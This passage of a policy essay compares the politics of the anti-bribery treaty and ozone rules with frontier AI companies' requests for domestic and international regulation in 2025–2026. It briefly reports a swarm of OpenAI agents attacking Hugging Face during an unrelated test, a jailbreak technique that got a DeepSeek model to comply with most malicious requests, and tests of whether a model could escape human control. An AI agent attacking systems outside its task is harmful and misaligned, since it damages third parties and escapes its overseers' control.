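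That assumption is doubtful. The most competitive markets may have had more bribery to begin with, so treaty companies could have cut more there. The data also include only 12 cases involving Chinese companies, against 431 involving American ones. This seems more likely to be because fewer investigators are looking at Chinese companies, though those companies may bribe less than people suppose. The evidence for displacement is fairly good, since two different methods give results in the same direction, but the estimate that it outweighs the treaty's benefits in some markets is much weaker.

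### Does strict enforcement hurt American companies?

Complying with the FCPA is expensive even for a company that loses no contracts. Brewster cites an estimate that Walmart would spend over $1 billion on lawyers and accountants in a single case. A company that fears prosecution may also stay out of a corrupt country, even if it could have done business there honestly.

Several studies find that companies from treaty countries cut back their business in corrupt markets. In *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, D'Souza (2009) compared exports from countries that implemented the treaty at different times, and to importers with different levels of corruption. Crippa and colleagues list her work among the studies that found a retreat. Basarik Kasap, in *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention*, challenges the idea that the treaty harms exports to corrupt markets, and separates countries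 that only ratified it from those that enforce it.

The effect may depend on how corrupt the market is. In a separate study of 3,871 companies between 2006 and 2011, Crippa found that companies bound by anti-bribery laws were 27 percent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries, but 52 percent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. A strict law at home may help a manager refuse a bribe when the official is willing to deal without one, but it doesn't help when the official insists.

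Europeans have made the opposite complaint. In 2019 the Gauvain report, commissioned by the French government, accused the United States of using the FCPA as a weapon of economic warfare, mainly against European companies. In a 2025 order, President Trump said that enforcement was damaging American competitiveness. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) presents both accusations without judging which is right.

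Both could be partly right. A large fine on Alstom hurts a competitor of General Electric, but the threat of a fine on General Electric helps a Chinese company that no prosecutor can reach. American companies that compete mainly with Europeans should therefore gain more from strict enforcement than those whose main competitors are Chinese. None of these studies compares the two groups directly.

### The 2025 pause

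In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause FCPA enforcement and review its open cases. The department dropped about half of its FCPA investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It also ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early. These agreements let a company avoid trial as long as it meets certain conditions.

The department did not abandon the law. Compliance Chief 360's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement post-FCPA Pause* describes a May 2025 memo that gave priority to bribery harming the competitiveness of US businesses. Under new guidelines issued in June, prosecutors should consider whether a bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, and should avoid placing undue burdens on American companies abroad.

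In principle, this could help American exporters more than even-handed enforcement did, because it gives priority to pursuing foreign companies that bribe their way past American bidders over American companies that do the same to foreign bidders. But according to Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*, the department has also said that it will not stretch the law to cover cases with marginal links to the United States and will defer to foreign authorities where appropriate. These limits rule out some of the foreign companies whose bribes hurt American companies most.

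The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the Convention, which forbids members to let national economic interest influence their investigations and prosecutions. The United States had wanted other countries to accept this kind of rule, because a government that protects its own exporters puts other countries' exporters at a disadvantage.

The British, French and Swiss authorities that handle foreign bribery responded quickly, announcing a joint taskforce in March 2025. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe will uphold anti-corruption norms without the United States, but does not expect this to be easy. Before 2022 Britain, France and Switzerland had together sanctioned 51 companies, a third of the American total.

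American enforcement continued on a smaller scale. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, said in December 2025 that it "is not slowing down". That month a Texas jury convicted Ramon Rovirosa of bribery-related charges in one of the first FCPA cases brought since Trump's return to office, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for December 2025*. The law firm's March 2026 edition reported a company's coordinated settlement with the United States and France. In October 2026 a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft-maintenance company owned by Lufthansa, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials, according to that month's edition. BizJet itself had settled in 2012, so the plea is weak evidence of the department's willingness to bring new cases.

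The Justice Department brought its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). The act, which Congress passed in 2023, makes it a crime for foreign officials to demand bribes from American companies. Because it targets the official instead of the company, in theory it can protect American exporters without reducing anyone's ability to compete. WilmerHale warns that these cases may still lead prosecutors to examine the companies' own conduct.

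Nephew (2026) concludes in *A Year Later* that the pause and staffing cuts have weakened American enforcement. Carothers (2026) agrees in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* that the disruption has been harsh but sees some resilience at home and abroad. Cases took years to build even before the pause, so the number of settlements in 2026 is a poor guide to how many investigations the Justice Department is now starting.

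### One complaint, two remedies

American politicians argued for a treaty in 1997, and for a pause in enforcement in 2025, by saying that the FCPA put US companies at a disadvantage. The same two-company contract helps explain why one complaint could support both policies. The table shows the American company's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| Competitor | US enforces the FCPA | US stops enforcing it | Both countries enforce a ban |
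|---|---|---|---|
| German company in 1996, free to bribe | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| German company in 2025, bound by German law | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Chinese company in 2025, free in practice | 0 | 40 | 50 |

An American company facing a Chinese competitor in 2025 seems to have the same choices as one facing a German competitor in 1996. Extending the bribery ban to the competitor is still worth slightly more to it than a pause in American enforcement, so seeking extension is the better choice only if a pause is less than 1.25 times as likely. In the 1990s, Congress had refused for years to severely weaken the law, and a treaty was within reach. By 2025, nobody expected China to accept and enforce a ban, while a president could pause American enforcement by signing an order.

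The treaty's success against German companies strengthened the case for a pause. Once Germany enforces a ban, an American company that can bribe freely is in the position German companies were in before 1997, with an expected profit of $80 million. Extending a rule to other countries can therefore weaken it, because each country gains by relaxing its own rule once the others have accepted it.

No real company could count on that $80 million. Bribery remained a crime, as Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) noted, and a later administration could prosecute bribes from the previous five years. British and French laws also apply to many American companies. Most large exporters had already paid for compliance systems, which makes them a little like the power companies that had installed mercury controls and no longer wanted the rule repealed.

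This may be why business groups were much quieter the second time. In 1998 chief executives and trade associations publicly backed the treaty, but there seems to have been no comparable campaign for the 2025 pause. Trump had attacked the FCPA in a television interview in 2012, and his order probably reflected his own views more than lobbying by exporters.

American companies also have reason to fear what other governments will do. The $80 million lasts only while Germany enforces its ban. If Germany relaxes enforcement too, both companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and each can expect only $40 million.

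## What AI companies have asked for since rules began to bind them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have faced binding rules for little more than a year. US exporters fought the FCPA for a decade before they campaigned for a treaty, but AI companies have made several kinds of request at once. Some want the rules delayed, some want restrictions on Chinese competitors, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants stricter domestic rules than the US government does.

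### The rules in December 2026

The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, its developer must normally also test it, reduce any large-scale risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties and to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

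The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a model in Europe, so OpenAI and China's DeepSeek face the same duties there. Like the EU's carbon rules for airlines, it weighs most on companies that do most of their business in Europe, such as the French developer Mistral. From 9 December, another EU law makes companies liable for harm from defective software even if they were not negligent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

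California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't let California block a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws.

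The federal government has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 it showed that it could take a frontier model off the market. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes this as a shutdown of international access on national security grounds. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

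Of these rules, the export order came closest to binding an American developer alone. For 19 days, foreign customers could not get Anthropic's best models, while Chinese developers could keep selling theirs. But a company could hardly ask other countries to copy the American system, because in November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, The Information reported.

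The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves room for later legislation.

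### Delay in Europe and a single rulebook in America

The clearest request for relief came in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone key parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that complex and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. They wanted looser rules at home rather than similar rules for American and Chinese developers. The Commission refused a general pause. It later proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the main duties for general-purpose models, which are the ones that bind frontier developers.

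OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with those duties. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

In the United States, companies have complained most about having to follow different state laws. In proposals to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for federal policy to override these laws. Anthropic also preferred one national standard, but its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* opposed blocking states from acting if the federal government did not, and the company went on to support the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A national standard can be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaces, so a company that asks for one may want something close to repealing those laws or something close to extending them nationwide.

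Rivalry with China was another argument against domestic rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of all. Opponents of regulation can make this argument whether or not China would accept rules of its own.

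### Restricting Chinese competitors

Anthropic has repeatedly asked for curbs on Chinese developers. In *2028* (2026), published in May, the company urged the US government to close loopholes in its export controls on advanced chips and to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

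The case depends on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that China's Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. OpenAI wanted to restrict sales of Chinese models as well as China's supply of chips. Its March 2025 proposal urged allied countries to ban Chinese models that endangered users' privacy or security.

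These measures would hold rivals back without extending any safety rule to them. A Chinese developer with fewer chips has higher costs but no new duty to test its models. Anthropic's evidence could support a request for such a duty. The company reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. US government testers also found that, when they used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic nevertheless mainly proposed widening the American lead, which it said would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

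Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes stronger controls on them. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted in March 2025 that Anthropic's support for such controls put it at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft. Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were still on opposite sides over China and open-source AI in December 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on AI legislation (Parekh, 2026).

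Nvidia is bound by US export controls but would gain little from a push to extend them to foreign competitors. American makers of chip tools compete with Dutch and Japanese companies, on which allied governments could impose similar controls. Nvidia's main competitor in China not bound by these controls is Huawei, and the Chinese government will not forbid Huawei to sell chips at home. Nvidia therefore asks for looser controls. Anthropic benefits from the same controls that reduce Nvidia's sales, because they raise its Chinese competitors' costs.

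### The June call for a US-led coalition

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI at a closed lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in France. PYMNTS reports that, according to a source who spoke to CNBC, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the members to exclude China and to cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and risks from cyberattacks and bioterrorism. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for something closer to a scientific body, an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate.

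Amodei gave a fuller version in an essay from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, starting with American law. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Democracies would then form a coalition, coordinate these policies, share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, and deny both to countries outside it. Amodei called the MATCH Act, which would press allies to copy US controls on chipmaking equipment, a good first step.

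This proposal would extend the rules to foreign competitors and penalize countries that stay out, so it resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Any country prepared to meet the coalition's standards could eventually join. But those standards go well beyond model testing. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, whereas countries could join the Montreal Protocol without changing how they governed their citizens.

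The coalition would also miss most of the competitors these companies worry about. Nearly all the strongest models come from American developers, which a US law would cover, or Chinese developers, which a coalition without China would leave out. The coalition could still make the rules in Europe, Japan and elsewhere compatible, which Amodei says would be less burdensome for industry. Compatible rules would save a company money even if its rivals faced no new costs.

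The lunch came at a bad time, five days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which had heightened Europeans' fears that Washington could switch off technology they depended on. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead role in setting standards.

### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The think tank IFP says more than 1,300 people signed the letter, and reads it as making three claims: AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks.

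The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development through international coordination. They did not ask for an immediate speed limit. Neither the United States nor China would slow down on the other's word, so each would need a way to verify that the other had done so. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* compares the tools they would need to those that made nuclear agreements possible. IFP recommends that the two governments use their talks on AI to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities.

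The employees signed the letter as individuals, so it is weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Within seven weeks, though, the heads of several of the companies were using its language.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test unrelated to the platform. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

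He did not propose to halt training. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
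- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself voluntarily and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A company that does this bears a burden its rivals don't, as it would under a law that only its own country had passed, so it has the same reason to want the rules extended to them. But it can drop its commitment without anyone's permission, while US exporters could not opt out of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Anthropic's closest rivals without such a commitment are American, so extending the rules begins with a federal law.

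Developers would struggle to take the second step on their own. Anthropic had already raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause by June. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to waive that law for this purpose.

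For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. Amodei argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

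How much American developers can slow down without China doing the same depends on their lead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In May, Anthropic had estimated the lead at several months, so by its own figures the United States probably could not gain that much time alone. It would need either China's agreement or a longer lead, which Anthropic expects export controls to provide.

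### A speed limit of 14 days

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an earlier post in the same newsletter, gave the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

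Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop altogether and finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes it might take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Anthropic's wait would then add at most 84 days in total, and the legal version 360 to 540. The true delay would be shorter, because a developer could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

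An 84-day wait would probably fit within the American lead of several months, but a 540-day wait would not, unless the lead grew to something like the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Amodei nevertheless proposes the 540-day wait as American law, not as a term of a treaty. The risk of losing the lead may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers if they keep up partly by distilling American models.

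In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

### How other companies replied

The heads of three competing developers endorsed the September essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, neither Musk nor Hassabis says whether he would accept limits that did not also apply to Chinese developers.

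Altman went further than the other two. He said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had promised, and he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. According to ABC News, he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both companies had begun to follow through by November, when Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside groups.

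On 23 September Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. In June Amodei had wanted a coalition without China, but the agreements he described in September would have to include it.

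Other American companies were less keen. Roytburg cites Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as an example of the industry's disunity. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked the team, so it used an open Chinese model instead. A ban on Chinese models of the kind OpenAI once proposed could have made that model unavailable. Delangue thinks the bigger danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI.

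### What the governments answered

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers and used to be his AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He said they were the frontier, so they could agree not to build superintelligence. In return, they might want an antitrust waiver or an approval process that would replace product liability, but Constantin reports that Sacks opposed both. He said a waiver would let them "form a cartel". If they would not slow down without the government, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

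Sacks assumed that a developer can slow down alone without losing too much ground to competitors that keep going, while Amodei based his plan on the assumption that it mostly can't. Altman's remark about OpenAI's own slowdowns partly supports Sacks's view, at least for short ones.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The White House accord followed a week later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start".

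The administration was also talking to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September, and China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. In November Amodei praised the White House for steps towards an incident hotline with China. But on the day of his summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. A week later he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

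A hotline would require governments to tell each other about incidents, but it would not impose on Chinese developers any of the duties American ones have. It could still help later, because a real agreement would require the two governments to exchange far more sensitive information.

Roytburg reports that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests at the summit, but Anthropic's Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking an agreement. In July, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny other countries technology.

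### Who wants whom bound

The table sorts the requests by the rule each company already faces and the one it wants for others.

| Who is bound | By what | Whom they want bound | By what means | Would they accept the rule without foreign matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | EU AI Act, SB 53, White House accord; export order in June 2026 | American rivals, then developers in other democracies, then China's | Federal law, a coalition of democracies, agreements with China; also chip controls | Yes for testing, evaluators and a 14-day wait; no for a pause |
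| OpenAI | EU AI Act, SB 53, White House accord; limited release of GPT-5.6 | Frontier developers in general | Federal framework, international testing standards, shared incident reports | Yes for evaluators and some slowdowns; unclear for strict limits |
| Google DeepMind | EU AI Act, SB 53, White House accord | Developers in a US-led coalition | Common standards | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI | EU AI Act, SB 53, White House accord | Not specified | Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay | Unclear |
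| Meta | EU AI Act, SB 53, White House accord | No clear request | None | Signed the accord but refused the EU code |
| Nvidia | Chip export controls, White House accord | Nobody | Looser export controls | No for the chip controls |
| Mistral and other European companies | EU AI Act | Nobody | A two-year delay | Not on the original timetable |

The answers in the last column depend on how much a rule would slow a company. Testing and outside evaluators cost money but don't have to delay a model for long, and Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted evaluators without waiting for China to do the same. A pause would use up the American lead, and Amodei would accept one only if China paused too.

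The table also shows how much these requests differ from those of US exporters in 1998, who had been bound by a ban for two decades and wanted other countries to adopt it. SB 53 requires disclosure, while Anthropic wants other countries to adopt compulsory testing and the power to block a model. No American statute yet contains either, so Anthropic is asking for new domestic rules and their extension abroad at the same time.

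## Whether regulated AI companies would push for international agreements

US exporters backed a treaty against bribery, and DuPont backed a limit on CFCs. Frontier AI developers only partly share the conditions under which those companies acted. The table compares the three cases.

| Condition | Foreign bribery | CFCs | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly domestic rule | Modest for most firms, high for those caught | Lost sales in the 1970s, stricter rules expected by 1986 | Low; the costly rules are voluntary or only proposed |
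| Hard to repeal or block | Yes | Yes, once a lawsuit forced the EPA to act | Unclear |
| Foreign, unbound rivals | European bidders for the same contracts | European producers, mostly selling in other markets | Chinese developers, but the closest rivals are American |
| Similar cost to rivals | Yes | Lower for Europe at first | Probably higher for testing; for waiting, it depends on who is ahead |
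| Observable compliance | Poor | Fairly good, through trade records and air samples | Possibly good for large training runs, poor for research |
| Home government with leverage and the will to use it | Yes, from 1993 | Yes | Strong leverage, little will |

The American rules now in force cost frontier developers little, because California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and the White House accord is voluntary. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A compulsory wait between generations of models would cost far more, but it exists only in Anthropic's own 14-day policy and its proposal for a federal law.

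A company can also respond to a rule it only expects, as DuPont did in 1986. AI companies have some reason to expect stricter rules. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slow. Politicians might find AI safety rules as awkward to repeal as a ban on bribery. But DuPont faced an agency under a court deadline, and AI companies face nothing like that in Washington. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that they could regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

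Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so a federal law would bind them without any treaty. But Chinese developers are close enough behind to compete. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and a JPMorgan analysis that found the Chinese models much cheaper to run. Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and keep them, so an agreement could restrict only future releases.

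A testing rule would probably cost Chinese developers more than American ones, at least at first. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently all Chinese, in which only 3.6 percent, or about 31 models, came with a safety report from the developer. American developers already have the staff and methods for testing, so under the "more than twice" condition a shared rule might even leave them better off than no rule. This advantage may not last, since Tencent recently published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for the most serious risks, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

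Published comparisons of AI governance with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, mostly concern how governments cooperate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and help for countries that would bear the costs. It predicts that cooperation on AI will be harder because the technology moves faster and competition is more immediate. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the protocol as a precedent for a single international body that would do the most advanced AI research while everyone else observed a moratorium. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as an example of a product that harms people who had no part in making or using it.

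Company support depends most on whether there are alternative technologies to sell. DuPont could sell substitutes once governments restricted CFCs, but an AI developer that has to delay new models can only go on selling its existing ones. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute may be better safety techniques, which would let a company pass tests that its rivals fail. Writers on AI have written much less about the bribery treaty than about CFCs, although the treaty is the closer precedent for companies that complain about foreign competitors.

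### A request that came before the law

The FCPA was almost 20 years old when US exporters united behind a treaty, but AI company leaders called for international agreements at a much earlier stage of domestic regulation. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, before SB 53 existed, Amodei linked American rules to Chinese competition. He worried that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead, and that this could undermine American legislation on AI's risks. By September 2026, he and Altman were asking the UN Security Council for international agreements, though no American statute yet required a developer to test or delay a model.

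The companies' statements therefore can't be used to test the claim that domestic rules turn companies into advocates of international ones. The companies may be preparing for rules they expect, or they may believe the risks are serious and would ask for an agreement under any domestic law. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 is also weak evidence, because Amodei held similar views before it.

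Europe is a slightly better test because the AI Act came first there. Mistral and other European companies responded by asking for a delay. This counts against the claim that regulated firms always push to extend their rules to foreign competitors, but not against the claim that they do so under certain conditions. The act already applied to foreign models sold in Europe, and a delay seemed achievable, so the companies had little reason to campaign at length for rules elsewhere.

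Testing this pattern would require a burdensome American law. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days and the pattern holds, Meta, Google and SpaceXAI should start lobbying for Chinese developers to face the same wait. Companies just above the law's threshold should lobby harder than those just below it. The evidence would be stronger if a later president offered to drop the rule and the companies kept asking for a treaty. It would count against the pattern if they cited Chinese competition as a reason to repeal the wait. Anthropic would be a poor test because it is already asking for an international agreement.

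### A rule that costs time

Most of the rules in earlier cases cost money. A compulsory wait costs time, which changes what a bound firm gains from extension.

**Illustration.** An American developer has a six-month lead over a Chinese one. A new American law makes it wait three months with each generation of models. If the Chinese developer waits v months per generation, the lead after n generations is

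6 − n × (3 − v)

months. The table shows three cases.

| Chinese developer's wait | Lead after one generation | Lead after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0 |
| One month | 4 months | 2 months |
| Three months | 6 months | 6 months |

The six-month lead comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The three-month wait matches the longest proposed for American law. With Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the same lead would last about 13 generations.

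Extending the rule to foreign competitors would help an American AI developer more than it helped the home firm in the two-firm model, where equal costs restored less than half of that firm's lost profit. If foreign developers had to wait just as long, the American developer would keep its whole lead. Repeal would help less, because it can't recover time already lost. A firm that gets a costly pollution rule repealed can earn its old profit again the next year, but if Congress dropped the required wait after one generation of models, the American developer would still have lost three months.

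A developer should therefore push to extend a domestic rule to foreign competitors before the rule takes effect, or at least before its lead over them runs out. This could partly explain why AI companies asked for international coordination so early. It also gives them a strong reason to demand the opposite, that no one regulate them until China is bound by the same rules.

Undetected cheating would do more damage under an AI agreement than under an anti-bribery one. If a competitor secretly ignores an agreed three-month wait for each generation of models, an American developer with a six-month lead loses half of it after one generation and all of it after two, and a fine would not restore it. An exporter that loses a contract to a bribe can at least compete for the next one. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a violation within about one generation, whereas prosecutors have often taken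 years to build a bribery case.

A developer will accept a greater risk that its competitor cheats on an agreement if its own country already regulates it. Without an agreement, an unregulated developer keeps its six-month lead, so signing one puts that lead at risk. A developer already regulated at home will lose its lead in two generations anyway, so it is no worse off signing even an agreement that its competitor will probably break. A domestic law could therefore make American companies willing to accept weaker inspection than they would demand today.

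The illustration leaves out a lot, such as Chinese developers' use of distillation. A developer could also do other work while it waits. And if AI doubles the speed of research, a three-month wait loses what would once have been six months of progress.

### What Chinese developers already have to do

China regulates AI more extensively than American debate often suggests. Eco-Business's *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that global rules therefore don't have to begin with the United States and its allies. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file their services with the authorities, and many need a security assessment. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can declare generative AI features in apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in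 China* (2026).

AI-generated content must also carry labels. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of this rule has intensified. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking it, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

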